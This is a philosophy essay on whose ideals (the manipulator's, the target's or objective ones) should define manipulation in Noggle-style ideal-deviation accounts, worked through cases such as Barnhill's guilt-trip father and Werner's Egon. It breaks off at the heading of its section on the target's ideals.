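# Whose ideals set the standard in ideal-deviation accounts of manipulation

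## What ideal-deviation accounts say and where the question of whose ideals arises

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. Ideal-deviation accounts focus on the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. On these accounts, influence is manipulative when it moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal, meaning the condition they should be in, such as being true, in line with the person's reasons, or appropriate to the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) classifies these as "trickery" accounts, as opposed to accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason and accounts on which it is a kind of pressure.

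An ideal-deviation account has to specify whose ideals set the standard. They could be the manipulator's or the target's, or the standard could apply regardless of what either believes. The choice affects which acts count as manipulation and who can obey a rule against it. This matters as much for an AI system instructed not to manipulate its overseers as it does for a parent or a salesman.

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill describes two cases in which a father, Mike, spends a weekend with his daughter Janice. In the first, Guilt Trip, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and Mike thinks she should save her money. He tells her over and over that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels very guilty and cancels. In the second, Guilt Talk, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike has found out, and he tells her over and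 over that what she did was wrong and that she should return the money. Janice feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill counts Guilt Trip as manipulation but not Guilt Talk, and most readers will probably agree.

In both cases Mike repeatedly makes Janice feel guilty until she does what he wants. He need not hide anything in either case. In Guilt Trip, Janice may see what her father is doing and still feel guilty. The comparison is imperfect because in Guilt Trip Mike argues from fear when his real objection is the expense, and some of the intuition may come from that. The difference Barnhill relies on is that guilt over embezzlement is warranted, while that much guilt over a holiday is not.

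Barnhill holds that whether the guilt is warranted depends on Mike's own standard, and to get her verdict she has to add to Guilt Trip that Mike himself regards the guilt he causes as excessive. If he said the same words but sincerely believed that a daughter who frightens her parents ought to feel terrible about it, then by his own standard he would be doing to Janice just what he does in Guilt Talk. By Janice's standard, the answer would depend on what she thinks a daughter owes her parents. A bystander might reply that the guilt is out of proportion whatever either of them thinks. A remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer to the bystander's view. It suggests that making someone feel guilty about what she prefers to do is perhaps not manipulative if the thing is seriously immoral, and it doesn't mention what either party believes about its morality.

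### Three levers and their ideals

The account that Barnhill applies to these cases comes from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Noggle argued that manipulation does not always involve deception, since people also manipulate by tempting, sulking, conditioning and playing on emotions, often in full view. The wrong of manipulating people therefore needs a theory separate from the wrong of deceiving them. He proposed that in all these cases the manipulator tries to lead the other person astray. He pictured the manipulator as treating the target like a machine and adjusting her three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and to act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from it.

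The account sets two ideals for beliefs. The first is that a belief should be true, so lying is manipulative. The second is that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation at hand, so someone can manipulate without saying anything false. The "only if" rules out red herrings and flooding someone with irrelevant facts until she cannot concentrate on the relevant ones. The "if" rules out keeping quiet about something that matters.

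Desires should be subjectively rational, which for Noggle means that they conform to the person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Conditioning can break this link by implanting a desire without changing any belief. Temptation also breaks it, because the tempted person still knows what she has most reason to do but most strongly desires something else. Philosophers call this condition akrasia, or weakness of will.

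The ideals for emotions are harder to specify, because the conditions under which an emotion is appropriate vary from one emotion to the next. An emotion should at least rest on true beliefs and suit the occasion. In one of Noggle's stories, Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Some sadness is appropriate. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead, and that is manipulative even if all of Peter's beliefs about the picnic are true. Emotions also direct attention, a point Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, and they should direct it to whatever is most important in the situation. Jack, who is discussing with Jill whose family to visit over the holidays, reminds her that her employer may be about to lay people off, because an anxious Jill is easier to bully. The threat to her job may be real, but it has no bearing on the holidays.

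Noggle built the account to fit eight cases, all of which he takes to be manipulation.

| Case | Lever | Ideal missed |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler posing as a police officer gets a woman to withdraw her life savings | Belief | Truth |
| A charity collects donations without mentioning that most of the money goes to overhead | Belief | Attending to what is relevant |
| Iago, in *Othello*, feeds Othello worthless "evidence" that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful | Belief | Attending only to what is true and relevant |
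| Iago plays on Othello's anger and jealousy until he murders her | Emotion | Appropriateness |
| An advertiser, without an outright lie, suggests that a car will make its owner the epitome of youth and sex appeal | Belief | Attending only to what is true and relevant |
| Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread | Desire | Agreement with Christ's own view of his reasons |
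| A man sulks until his friend, who already knew he was upset, gives in | Emotion | Salience in proportion to relevance |
| Students pay attention to the psychologist B. F. Skinner only when he steps toward the door, until he is lecturing from the hallway | Desire | Agreement with Skinner's own view of his reasons |

Two of the verdicts depend on details of the cases. The Skinner story counts as manipulation of desire only if the students conditioned him. If he had instead come to believe that his lecture was more interesting the closer he stood to the door, his desire to stand there would have matched his beliefs. In the sulking case, the friend already knows that the sulker is upset, so the sulking adds no information and only makes that fact weigh more than it should. Noggle illustrates this with a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's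 turn, and Hansel sulks to make his preference count for more than the agreement allows.

### Counselling by non-rational means

On this account, whether a technique is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the lever, so the same technique can be manipulative when one person uses it and harmless when another does. Suppose someone describes the plight of starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper moral weight. She is working on his emotions rather than offering an argument, but Noggle concludes that she does not manipulate him, because she is trying to bring his emotions closer to where they should be. He calls this "non-rational counselling". Behaviour therapy can also be counselling of this kind, since a psychologist may use the same kind of conditioning as Skinner's students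 to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes she has reason to do.

This is probably the account's strongest advantage over theories that define manipulation by its method. If every non-rational influence were manipulative, graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking would be manipulative, and so would dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents both examples as difficulties for such theories. An ideal-deviation account can classify the smoking campaign as non-manipulative, because a smoker who becomes more frightened of smoking is presumably closer to the right amount of fear. Noggle notes that counsellors can still be pushy or cruel, or fail to respect a person's right to reject their counsel, but these are faults other than manipulation.

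The judgment that the Rwanda appeal is benign assumes an answer to the question of whose ideals apply. Noggle says the speaker aims at what she *takes to be* the morally proper weight. Suppose the listener has thought about it and concluded that distant suffering has only a small claim on him. She is then moving him toward her ideal and away from his own. Whether she counts as counselling him or playing on his emotions depends on which ideal is the standard, not on how vivid her description is.

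### A formula and its baseline

A little notation helps to show which part of the account is in dispute. It is not Noggle's, nor anyone else's in this literature. An act is manipulative on reading *k* when the manipulator means it to increase the distance between the target's state and the ideal state fixed by *k*, compared with not acting:

*d*(*s*₁, *I*ₖ) > *d*(*s*₀, *I*ₖ)

Here *s*₁ is the state that the manipulator means to bring about in the target, *s*₀ is the state that the manipulator expects the target to be in otherwise, *I*ₖ is the ideal, and *d* is distance. The subscript *k* can take three values:

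- On the **manipulator-ideals reading**, the standard is what the manipulator thinks ideal for the target.
- On the **target-ideals reading**, it is what the target thinks ideal for herself, or would think ideal under better conditions.
- On the **objective-ideals reading**, it is what is in fact ideal for the target, whatever either party believes.

In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones angry about something. To tell whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry Smith thinks it rational for Jones to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. To illustrate with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, Smith thinks Jones is at 2 and would stay there, and he means to bring him to 5. If Smith believes 5 is the right amount of anger, the distance between Jones's anger and the ideal shrinks from 3 to 0, and on the manipulator-ideals reading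 Smith has not manipulated him. But Jones disapproves of anger and thinks he should be at 1, so on the target-ideals reading the distance grows from 1 to 4 and Smith has manipulated him. If the right amount is in fact 3, the distance grows from 1 to 2, and Smith has also manipulated him on the objective-ideals reading.

Smith's expectations and aim are the same in all three calculations, and only the ideal changes. So on the second and third readings, Smith can manipulate Jones without realizing it, a consequence Noggle wanted to avoid.

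Hardly anyone's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal to begin with, so a target's ending up short of the ideal is not enough to show manipulation. Noggle therefore says in a footnote that the manipulator tries to make people fall further short of the ideals "than they already do". Micha Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) restates the account so that the test is whether the target's attitudes end up conforming less closely to the ideal than they otherwise would. The two baselines usually agree, but they give different results when a state is already changing. Suppose Janice feels guilty about Brazil on Friday and would get over it by Sunday, but Mike keeps talking so that she stays exactly as guilty as she was. He has not moved her further from the ideal than she was on Friday, but he has kept her further from it than she would otherwise have been on Sunday.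 Werner says explicitly that a manipulator may sometimes just hold a lever steady, and that seems right. His baseline also handles the reverse case better. Someone who slows a friend's slide into baseless panic leaves her worse off than she was that morning but better off than she would have been, and it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation for it. The formula therefore uses the counterfactual baseline.

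Distance from the ideal has to be measured separately for each belief, desire or emotion. Suppose that in Guilt Talk Mike exaggerates the harm that the embezzlement did, so that Janice will feel as guilty as she should. The lie moves her guilt toward the ideal but her belief away from it. Noggle's definition covers beliefs, desires *or* emotions, so the lie is enough to make the act manipulative. He also counts it as manipulation to push someone into a bad state as a step toward a good one, though he thinks this may sometimes be permissible. His definition describes an attempt, so a guilt trip that leaves Janice unmoved still qualifies. Barnhill, who amends the account in several ways, reserves "manipulation" for attempts that succeed.

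### Who fixes the ideal and what the ideal refers to

Who fixes an ideal is a different question from what the ideal refers to, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the ideal for desires, people should want to do what they themselves believe they have most reason to do. This ideal refers to the target's beliefs, but on the manipulator-ideals reading, the manipulator still fixes it.

Suppose a woman uses conditioning to make her brother dislike cigarettes, although he has weighed things up and believes that the pleasure is worth the risk for him. If her ideals set the standard, whether she has manipulated him depends on what those ideals are. If she thinks that people's desires should follow their own judgement, she has manipulated him, because she has moved him away from her ideal. But if she thinks that people's desires should serve their health, she has moved him toward her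 ideal and so has not manipulated him. Her ideals are the standard in both cases, but only the first ideal depends on his judgement. Similarly, the brother's own ideal might refer to someone else's opinion, for example if he thinks his desires in such matters should follow his doctor's advice.

Werner names two demands that correspond roughly to these two questions. The *endorsement requirement* is that the manipulator judge by ideals she holds. The *identification requirement* is that her judgement be about what is good for the target. Werner thinks Noggle left it unclear how far a manipulator has to put herself in the target's place to meet the second requirement. He suspects this is why the philosophers Alexander Fischer and Christian Illies misread the account as measuring manipulation by the target's ideals. As Werner points out, Noggle's text doesn't directly support their reading.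 Still, a reader could easily get that impression because the ideals repeatedly include the target's own beliefs.

Werner also separates two levels at which people can disagree about an ideal. They may dispute the general norm, for example whether an emotion should be judged by how well it makes important things salient, or they may accept the norm and dispute how it applies to one person in one situation. Both kinds of dispute appear in a case that Barnhill calls Movies, about the director Lars von Trier, whose film *Antichrist* a critic had found cheaply manipulative. Barnhill does not find his films manipulative, and she considers what such disagreements are about. Two viewers may share a norm but disagree about whether a film makes its audience excessively sad about the events it depicts. A third viewer may hold a different norm, granting that the sadness is excessive for the events but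 claiming that excessive sadness is the ideal response to a sad film.

An ideal-deviation account can be used to judge whether an act is manipulative only when its ideals are specific enough to apply to one person on one occasion, so agreeing on a general norm is not enough. Mike and Janice could agree that guilt should be proportionate to wrongdoing and still disagree about how much guilt the trip to Brazil deserves. Werner thinks Noggle was probably worried about this kind of disagreement, over how a norm applies, rather than disagreement over the norm itself.

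The same problem arises for Noggle's later work. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses a theory from his 2025 book, on which manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The mistake may be a faulty mental state, as in the 1996 account, or an akratic choice. One can still ask whose standards determine what counts as a mistake, and Werner, writing about an earlier version of the theory, remarks that it appears to stay neutral on that question.

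### The missing decision procedure

The question of whose ideals arises in Noggle's 1996 paper because two of the ideals are hard to define. Noggle first writes as if everyone knew what makes a belief relevant or an emotion appropriate, then concedes that this is far from true. People have no decision procedure for determining which information is relevant in a given situation. He mentions that this gap had long troubled artificial intelligence researchers, who called it the frame problem. There are no well-established criteria for appropriate emotions either. Reasonable people disagree about whether an occasion calls for anger or mere annoyance, or for shame or mere regret, and he doubts that there is an objective standard for these judgments.

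The gap does not affect all the levers equally. Whether a swindler is a police officer is a matter of fact, and whether Skinner wanted something he saw no reason to want is a fact about Skinner. But in five of Noggle's eight cases (the charity, the advertiser, the sulker and both of Iago's tricks), his verdict depends partly on relevance or appropriateness, so the account can't give a verdict without someone's judgement of what is relevant or appropriate. Noggle chose the manipulator's judgement, largely because lying works the same way, in that a liar asserts what she herself believes to be false.

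## The manipulator's own ideals as the standard

On the manipulator-ideals reading, one person manipulates another if and only if she intentionally influences his beliefs, desires or emotions so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what she considers ideal for him at that time. Werner words Noggle's view in roughly this way. Dunstan (2023), who defends the reading in the doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence*, notes that it allows double standards. A woman may think that anger is appropriate for her but not for her brother in the same situation. If she tries to make him angry, only her opinion about what is appropriate for him matters. If a man converts people to a creed and later loses his own faith, the change does not make his earlier influence manipulative, just as it does not make what he told them a lie.

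Whether Mike manipulated Janice depends on how much guilt he thought she should feel about Brazil, not on how much she actually should feel. This doesn't imply that ideals are subjective, as there may well be a correct amount.

It is less clear what the manipulator has to intend. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, asks whether she must aim to give the target a faulty state of mind, or only a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. He also asks whether she must be conscious of the fault. Dunstan answers the second question with the story of Joe, who wears down his wife Karen's confidence. When she is up for a promotion, he tells her it is only because her supervisor finds her attractive. When she wants to see her friends, he tells her they talk about her behind her back. Joe sincerely denies that he is manipulating her. He realizes only in a court-ordered programme after their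 separation that he was lowering her self-esteem to feel stronger himself. Dunstan thinks Joe was manipulating Karen all along, because he had opinions about what was ideal for her and was trying to move her away from it, although he hadn't admitted this to himself. Klenk's first question is harder, and it matters for some of the cases below.

### The parallel with lying

Noggle's first argument for this reading is based on the definition of lying. A man who says the train leaves at nine when he believes it leaves at ten is lying, even if it does leave at nine. Noggle regards lying as one way of manipulating people, so he wants the two concepts to match. If some other standard defined manipulation by assertion, a person could manipulate someone by saying what she takes to be true and relevant. She could also tell a sneaky lie to get someone to do what he would not otherwise have done, without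 manipulating him. Noggle finds both results counterintuitive. He therefore takes the manipulator's beliefs as the standard for assertions and, for the sake of symmetry, the manipulator's ideals as the standard for desires and emotions.

Dunstan supports the argument with examples of honest error. Physicians once taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four humours. Religions contradict one another, so some sincere missionaries must be teaching falsehoods. If manipulation depended only on whether the beliefs taught were true, these physicians and missionaries would be manipulators. Dunstan finds it absurd to class them with an abusive husband.

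The argument depends on a disputed definition of lying. Some philosophers hold that a lie must also be false, in which case the man at the station tried to lie and failed. Werner points out that someone who prefers this definition can keep the parallel without accepting Noggle's reading. A manipulator would then have to both believe she is leading someone astray and actually be doing so. Werner also reports a more radical response from the philosopher Jason Hanna, who favours objective ideals and denies that lying and manipulation are related kinds of act.

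Even on Noggle's definition of lying, the step from assertions to emotions is doubtful. Truth doesn't vary from person to person, so what a speaker believes is normally also what she thinks her listener should believe. But what she would feel can differ greatly from what she thinks he should feel, and she may have no settled view about the latter. Werner makes the related point that a speaker only has to avoid contradicting her own beliefs to avoid lying, whereas to avoid manipulating, on Noggle's reading, she has to consult her ideals about someone else's state of mind.

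### The argument from ignorance

Noggle's second argument is that it makes little sense to prohibit something when people can't tell that they are doing it. Someone who wants to influence a stranger may have no idea what the stranger considers ideal for himself, and she may be wrong about what is really true, relevant or appropriate. If either of those standards defined manipulation, people would often manipulate without knowing it. Noggle's standard is what she thinks ideal for him, which is all she can be sure of, so at least the manipulator is always in a position to know that she is manipulating.

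This is a good argument for including the manipulator's state of mind in the definition, but that can be done with the other standards too. Take Smith and Jones again, with the same invented numbers. Smith expects Jones's anger to stay at 2 and means to raise it to 5. Suppose that to manipulate people is to try to move them away from what one believes *their own* ideals to be. If Smith knows that Jones thinks he should be at 1, then Smith is manipulating him and can tell that he is. If Smith mistakenly thinks that Jones would approve of 5, he is not manipulating him. Jones's ideals are the standard, yet Smith can't break the rule unknowingly. (If Smith has no idea what Jones thinks, a rule could require him to ask.)

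An intention requirement can similarly be added to the objective standard, so that manipulation requires both that the influence actually leads the target away from what is ideal for him and that the manipulator believes it does. A person could then be sure of never manipulating anyone if she never did what she believed would lead others astray. Werner states the general point in terms of the guilty mind. On Noggle's reading, awareness of leading someone astray is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation, but the demand for a guilty mind only supports making it necessary.

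Some philosophers would not grant even that much. Werner reports that Hanna argues manipulation need not involve culpability, and that Kate Manne is at least sympathetic to the idea. A rule can also be useful to people who sometimes break it unknowingly. Drivers can exceed a speed limit without noticing, but it still gives them a reason to check the speedometer.

The manipulator's self-knowledge is also less reliable than the argument assumes. Noggle suggests that no one is better placed than the manipulator to tell whether she is trying to lead another person astray. In Joe's case, his wife's friends were better placed, and he recognised what he had been doing only after a divorce, a conviction for stalking and counselling.

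Dunstan goes further and counts some careless influence as manipulation. A customer asks John, a busy waiter, whether the vegetable soup is vegan. John has no idea, but he says yes to get to the next table, and the soup turns out to contain butter. He didn't lie, because he had no belief about the soup to contradict. Dunstan compares him to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, and amends the definition to include him. On this version, a person manipulates when she intentionally influences someone *without* intending that he meet what she considers ideal for him. This covers careless influence, which Noggle's definition misses, but it seems much too broad. A shopkeeper who puts flowers in the window to attract customers probably has no intentions about whether their beliefs, desires and emotions stay ideal.

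### Sincere influencers with bad ideals

Most criticism of the reading concerns Noggle's own conclusion that sincere influence isn't manipulative, however bad the influencer's ideals are. His first example is a racist who tries to stir up racial fears that he sincerely considers appropriate. Noggle says we cannot accuse this man of manipulation. We can criticize him for being a racist, and he may even be doing something worse than a "pretend" racist who stirs up the same fears manipulatively, because he really holds the pernicious beliefs. This is a fairly weak counterexample, at least if the racist is speaking to someone he regards as one of his own and, in a misguided way, cares about. He is then rather like someone who passes on a false rumour that he believes.

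The sincere advertiser, an example Noggle credits to Gillian Brock, is a little harder to accept as a non-manipulator, since advertisers use non-rational persuasion and have something to sell. Noggle replies that the sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate, just as an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. He suspects that sincere advertisers are rare. His own account gives a reason to agree, because believing in the product isn't enough to make an advertiser sincere in the relevant sense. Someone who thinks a car is excellent, but shows it surrounded by admirers because the image works on people, is drawing attention to something she considers irrelevant. To be sincere, she would have to think that the admirers are a relevant consideration in choosing a car.

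The same distinction helps with a case of Hanna's that Dunstan discusses. A cult leader recruits people with the usual cult tactics, sincerely believing that these tactics improve the recruits' capacity to see the truth. Hanna thinks the leader is manipulating them despite his sincerity. Dunstan agrees but thinks the manipulator-ideals reading can explain why. One common tactic is love bombing, in which members show a newcomer exaggerated affection to win his trust. The members have to show affection they don't feel, so they knowingly create a false belief along the way, whatever they think of the final result. For Noggle, that is enough to make it manipulation.

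Dunstan also claims that some techniques, including conditioning, are "unavoidably manipulative" when used intentionally. A defender of Noggle would find this too strong, because on Noggle's account therapists can use conditioning without manipulating anyone. If the cult leader thinks that members' desires should follow his commands whatever they believe, then conditioning them to obey moves them toward his ideal. Dunstan says that such a leader, if he is objective, must acknowledge that he has made them less ideal, but here Dunstan is applying a standard the leader doesn't hold.

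Noggle also considers people who sulk because they believe they are entitled to more attention than others. He thinks this is probably true of much of children's sulking, and of some adults. On his view, they are not manipulating anyone. This is harder to accept than the case of the racist, because sulking is on Noggle's original list of manipulative acts. Hansel manipulates Gretel when he sulks about the restaurant, because he knows it is her turn to choose. But on Noggle's view, if he were vain enough to think his tastes always matter more than hers, he could sulk in the same way, with the same effect on her, without manipulating her.

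Werner asks readers to imagine a racist school principal talking to a student from a group that his own group has oppressed for generations. He speaks in an elaborately condescending way to deepen her insecurity and make her afraid, because he thinks fear is good for her and will remind her of her proper place. He would count as a manipulator on Noggle's reading if, for instance, he considered his own tone of voice an inappropriate reason for her to be afraid. But he may equally regard his arrogance as an expression of real superiority, and thus as a good reason for her to feel awe and fear. In that case, he is only bringing her emotions into line with his ideal for her.

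Werner admits that intuitions about this may be mixed, so he makes the case harsher. Suppose the principal also wants to stop the student from thinking clearly, because he finds it fitting that she should submit to someone like him without thinking. Hanna describes using a tone of voice to keep someone from thinking for herself as a paradigm of manipulation. On Noggle's reading, however, the principal still isn't manipulating her, because he considers an unthinking student ideal. The comparison with the honest spreader of a false rumour no longer helps, because the principal is trying to make the student less able to examine anything rather than sharing an opinion she could examine.

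### Maria and Egon

Barnhill's case of Maria raises a different difficulty. Maria is an extreme narcissist and has no opinion about what is rationally or morally ideal for other people. When she plays on someone's fears to get what she wants, she isn't moving him away from her ideal for him, because she doesn't have one, and so the formula from the first section has no *I* from which to measure the distance. On this account, Maria can't manipulate anyone, although she is close to what many people picture as a manipulator. Dunstan's amendment would count her as a manipulator, since she never intends others to meet her ideals for them. But it would do so whenever she influences anyone, even when she gives a stranger correct directions.

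Egon, Werner's variation on Maria, does have ideals for other people. He values only satisfying his own desires, and he is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve his interests. He persuades, coerces, deceives and plays on emotions as it suits him. Whatever he does to others for his own benefit moves them toward his ideal for them, so by that standard he can never manipulate anyone while acting selfishly. Yet he treats everyone like a machine, which is how Noggle describes manipulators treating people.

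A reviewer of Werner's paper observed that Egon has the traits psychologists call the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and that people routinely describe those who have them as manipulative. Someone might still object that Egon is a clinical case, too disturbed to be responsible for what he does, and so perhaps not a manipulator. Werner replies that Egon is only the far end of a spectrum. Most people's views about what is good for others are somewhat biased in their own favour, and on the manipulator-ideals reading, the stronger the bias, the less often their self-serving influence counts as manipulation. One would expect the opposite, since self-centredness and lack of empathy seem typical of manipulators. In response to the defence that a biased person lacks a guilty mind, Werner suggests that people have some responsibility to overcome their biases. The philosopher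 Marcia Baron treats one kind of arrogance, presuming to know another person's needs better than that person does, as part of manipulativeness.

Egon's case is also a problem for the parallel with lying. If he tells a woman something he knows is false, and he thinks she should ideally believe whatever suits him, the account implies that he has lied to her without manipulating her, which is one of the two results Noggle wanted to avoid.

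Dunstan suggests a solution while discussing a similar character, Casanova, who thinks that people should believe whatever makes them attractive to the person they are pursuing. Casanova would happily convince a lovesick friend of religious doctrines that he thinks are false. Dunstan makes the general norms objective and leaves only their application to the manipulator. Beliefs should be true, whatever Casanova thinks about that, but his own view of what is true determines whether he is leading his friend away from the truth. This restores the match with lying and makes Egon a manipulator whenever he lies.

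It helps much less with relevance and appropriateness. Egon can accept that people should attend to what is relevant and still insist that his own wishes are always most relevant. The principal can accept that fear should suit the situation, but he thinks the student's situation calls for a great deal of it. Both accept the general norm but apply it outrageously. Noggle relied on the manipulator's judgement in the first place because people disagree about how to apply these norms.

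### When decent behaviour counts as manipulation

Werner thinks the strongest evidence against the reading comes from another set of cases. In one, Egon is sometimes too weak to live up to his own values. He gives in to social norms he doesn't endorse, or natural empathy briefly overcomes him, and he treats a woman honestly or kindly. Because this doesn't serve his interests, he believes he is leading her away from her ideal condition. In another, the principal still thinks it best for his student to remain uneducated, but one day he falls back on his professional habits and is more helpful, appreciative and informative than he thinks appropriate. On the manipulator-ideals reading, Egon manipulates the woman by being kind to her, and the principal manipulates his student by teaching her well.

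Noggle might accept these verdicts. He says explicitly that people act manipulatively if they try to make others fall short of what they themselves think is ideal, even if they are wrong about it, just as someone can lie by saying what happens to be true. But a liar who accidentally tells the truth is still trying to deceive someone, whereas the principal is telling his student things he believes so that she will understand them.

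A more promising reply is that the principal isn't *trying* to lead the student astray. He is being helpful out of habit, and the harm he imagines is at most a side effect. Noggle describes manipulation as involving an "insincere, conniving intention", and the principal's lapse isn't conniving. But many ordinary manipulators don't aim at the fault as such either. A swindler who poses as a police officer wants his victim to believe that he is one, and he knows the belief is false, but he has no interest in falsehood for its own sake. Similarly, the principal wants his student to understand the lesson, though he thinks it is bad for her to understand it. Klenk's question about intention therefore has to be answered, because both men are manipulators if it is enough to intend a state of mind that one considers faulty, and neither is if one has to aim at the fault itself.

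A possible intermediate position is to require that the manipulator's plan depend on the fault. The swindler's plan does, since a victim who knew the truth would keep her savings. Mike's plan in Guilt Trip does too, if a reasonable amount of guilt would not have made Janice cancel her holiday. The principal's teaching doesn't depend on anything being wrong with the student. This requirement would remove the reverse cases, but it adds to Noggle's definition and doesn't help with the cases of missed manipulation, in which nobody thinks there is a fault for the plan to depend on.

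### How far the appeal to other vices reaches

Noggle's general reply to the cases of missed manipulation is that manipulation is only one vice among others, so denying that the racist and the entitled sulker are manipulators does not excuse them. Racism and selfishness are also vices, but they call for different responses. Racism calls for refutation and education, and selfishness calls for attempts to awaken altruism and sympathy.

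The reply works well for the racist who shares his fears with a friend. The fault in his influence lies mostly in his beliefs, and calling him a manipulator would add little. The reply is less convincing when the complaint concerns what one person does *to* another. Selfishness explains why Egon wants things from people, but a selfish man could bargain for them openly. His victim's complaint is that he played on her fears instead, and she would have the same complaint against a manipulator with ordinary ideals.

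Noggle's own explanation of why manipulation is wrong supports her. He says that rational and moral agents aim to hold true beliefs, reason from what is relevant, act on the results and have fitting emotions, and that trying to thwart those aims treats someone as less than a person. He adds that leading people away from the ideal conditions is wrong just because the conditions "are in fact ideal". If so, Egon wrongs his victim in the way that manipulators do, whatever he thinks is ideal for her. The principal's good teaching counts as manipulation under the definition, but the explanation gives no reason to object to it if it thwarts none of the student's aims. So the definition uses the manipulator's ideals, while the explanation of the wrong uses the real ones, and they give the same result only when the manipulator's ideals are roughly correct.

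Pointing to other vices does not help with the reverse cases. In those cases, the reading implies a charge of manipulation that seems false, and the principal's racism does not make it true.

### The detection problem

On this reading, other people can rarely be sure whether manipulation has occurred. Noggle acknowledges this and compares manipulation with lying. An observer can tell whether someone lied by comparing what he said with what he believed, but must know much more about his state of mind to tell whether he manipulated someone without lying, as in the case of Smith and Jones. Noggle calls the difficulties "for all practical purposes intractable" and suspects that they are part of why the law prohibits fraud and perjury but not most other kinds of manipulation.

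The target may be no better placed than anyone else to tell whether he is being manipulated. In a case Noggle adapts from a referee, two people are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who annoys the person they are both courting by thinking about his work over dinner. His rival mentions a new finding in his field, knowing that it will start him thinking about work. The chemist may be grateful for the information and consider it relevant. But his rival considers it irrelevant to what he should be attending to at that dinner, so by the standard of her own ideals she is manipulating him.

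Noggle concludes that a norm against manipulation should work through self-examination and guilt instead of blame and punishment. He notes the paradox that we are most likely to know whether people are manipulative when we are close to them, yet in close relationships blame and punishment are often less appropriate than other kinds of moral persuasion.

Werner credits Manne with noticing that this closely mirrors Noggle's complaint about the target's ideals. If the target's ideals define manipulation, the manipulator may not know that she is manipulating, and if the manipulator's ideals define it, the target may not know that he is being manipulated. Werner suggests that Noggle might think the target's ignorance less serious, because it is more important for people to avoid manipulating than for others to be able to blame them afterwards. That priority is reasonable, but targets also need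 to recognize manipulation as it happens in order to resist it, and the manipulator's private sense of guilt doesn't help them do that.

Dunstan thinks critics exaggerate the problem, since people judge hidden states of mind all the time. A man may deny being racist, but if he votes for openly racist candidates and avoids people of other races, we are entitled to doubt him. Dunstan applies this to a television preacher who has predicted the end of the world for ten years while selling survival equipment to her followers. Her profits are evidence that she doesn't believe what she preaches.

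That is a fair point, and any account that mentions intentions involves some guesswork. But on this reading, the evidence often points both ways. The preacher's profits suggest that she is insincere, but they also give her a strong motive to convince herself. Likewise, evidence that a sulker is self-centred makes it more likely that he really thinks he deserves the attention, and so supports his defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a satisfactory theory should at least offer guidance for determining whether a given instance of influence is manipulative. The manipulator-ideals reading offers little guidance about the people observers have most reason to suspect.

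### Whether the reading can guide the manipulator

If the reading gives observers little help, the case for it depends on whether it helps people who are trying not to manipulate others. Werner argues that it doesn't give them enough guidance either, because the endorsement requirement (to judge by one's own ideals) conflicts with the identification requirement (to judge what is good for the target).

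Werner begins with the principal. An observer might say that the principal is mistaken about what is good for the student. But she might also say that his beliefs aren't about the student's good at all, because they are about his own longing for power and privilege. Werner compares a book that claims to be a biography of David Hume, although nothing in it corresponds to Hume's life and much of it resembles Aretha Franklin's. At some point such a book is too far from Hume's life to count as even a bad biography of him, and one can't say where that point lies without some idea of what a plausible biography of Hume would contain. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a belief is about what is good for the student without some view about what is good for her. But the reading is supposed to work without any such view.

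The same doubt can arise for a conscientious person thinking about her own influence. Suppose Mike wants to avoid manipulating Janice and asks himself how guilty she should feel about going to Brazil. He could imagine being in her place while keeping his own traits, including his caution about money. He would feel terrible about going, but that tells him little about what is good for Janice, who has different needs and commitments. Or he could imagine having all of her traits and values, in which case he would presumably enjoy the holiday without much guilt. But then he would be judging by ideals that are nearly hers rather than his own. Most sensible answers lie somewhere between these extremes, and Werner argues that one can't say where without taking a position on what is really ideal for Janice.

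A defender could reply that a rule against lying doesn't tell people how to discover the truth either, and nobody thinks it useless for that reason. But someone who is unsure when the train leaves knows how to follow the rule against lying, since she can say that she is unsure. Mike may know exactly what he would feel in Janice's place, both with his own values and with hers, and still not know which of these the rule is about. The gap seems limited, though, because the swindler gets the same answer either way. Werner's argument applies when the two people have different values, which is also when someone who worries about manipulating another person most needs advice.

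The obvious repair is to specify what it takes to judge someone else's good. Werner says a plausible version would require influencers, among other things, to attend to how the other person's situation and interests differ from their own, be aware of their own limitations, and be willing to discuss the other person's reasons with him openly. Egon would fail any such test. But if his beliefs about other people no longer qualify as ideals for them, then he, like Maria, has no ideals by which to judge what he does. Calling either of them a manipulator would require a standard that doesn't come from them.

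Noggle has since suggested that objective criteria may suit questions of public policy better, and his *Manipulation* (2025) defends the Mistake Account. Debate about that theory continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen for September 2026, with comments by four other authors in March 2027. Werner points out that Noggle presented an earlier version of the theory in 2020 as an extension of his 1996 account, not a revision, which may mean that he still regarded the manipulator's standards as decisive. If those standards determine what counts as a mistake, then Egon doesn't cause people to make a mistake when he gets them to serve him, and the objection applies to the new theory as well.

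## The target's ideals as the standard

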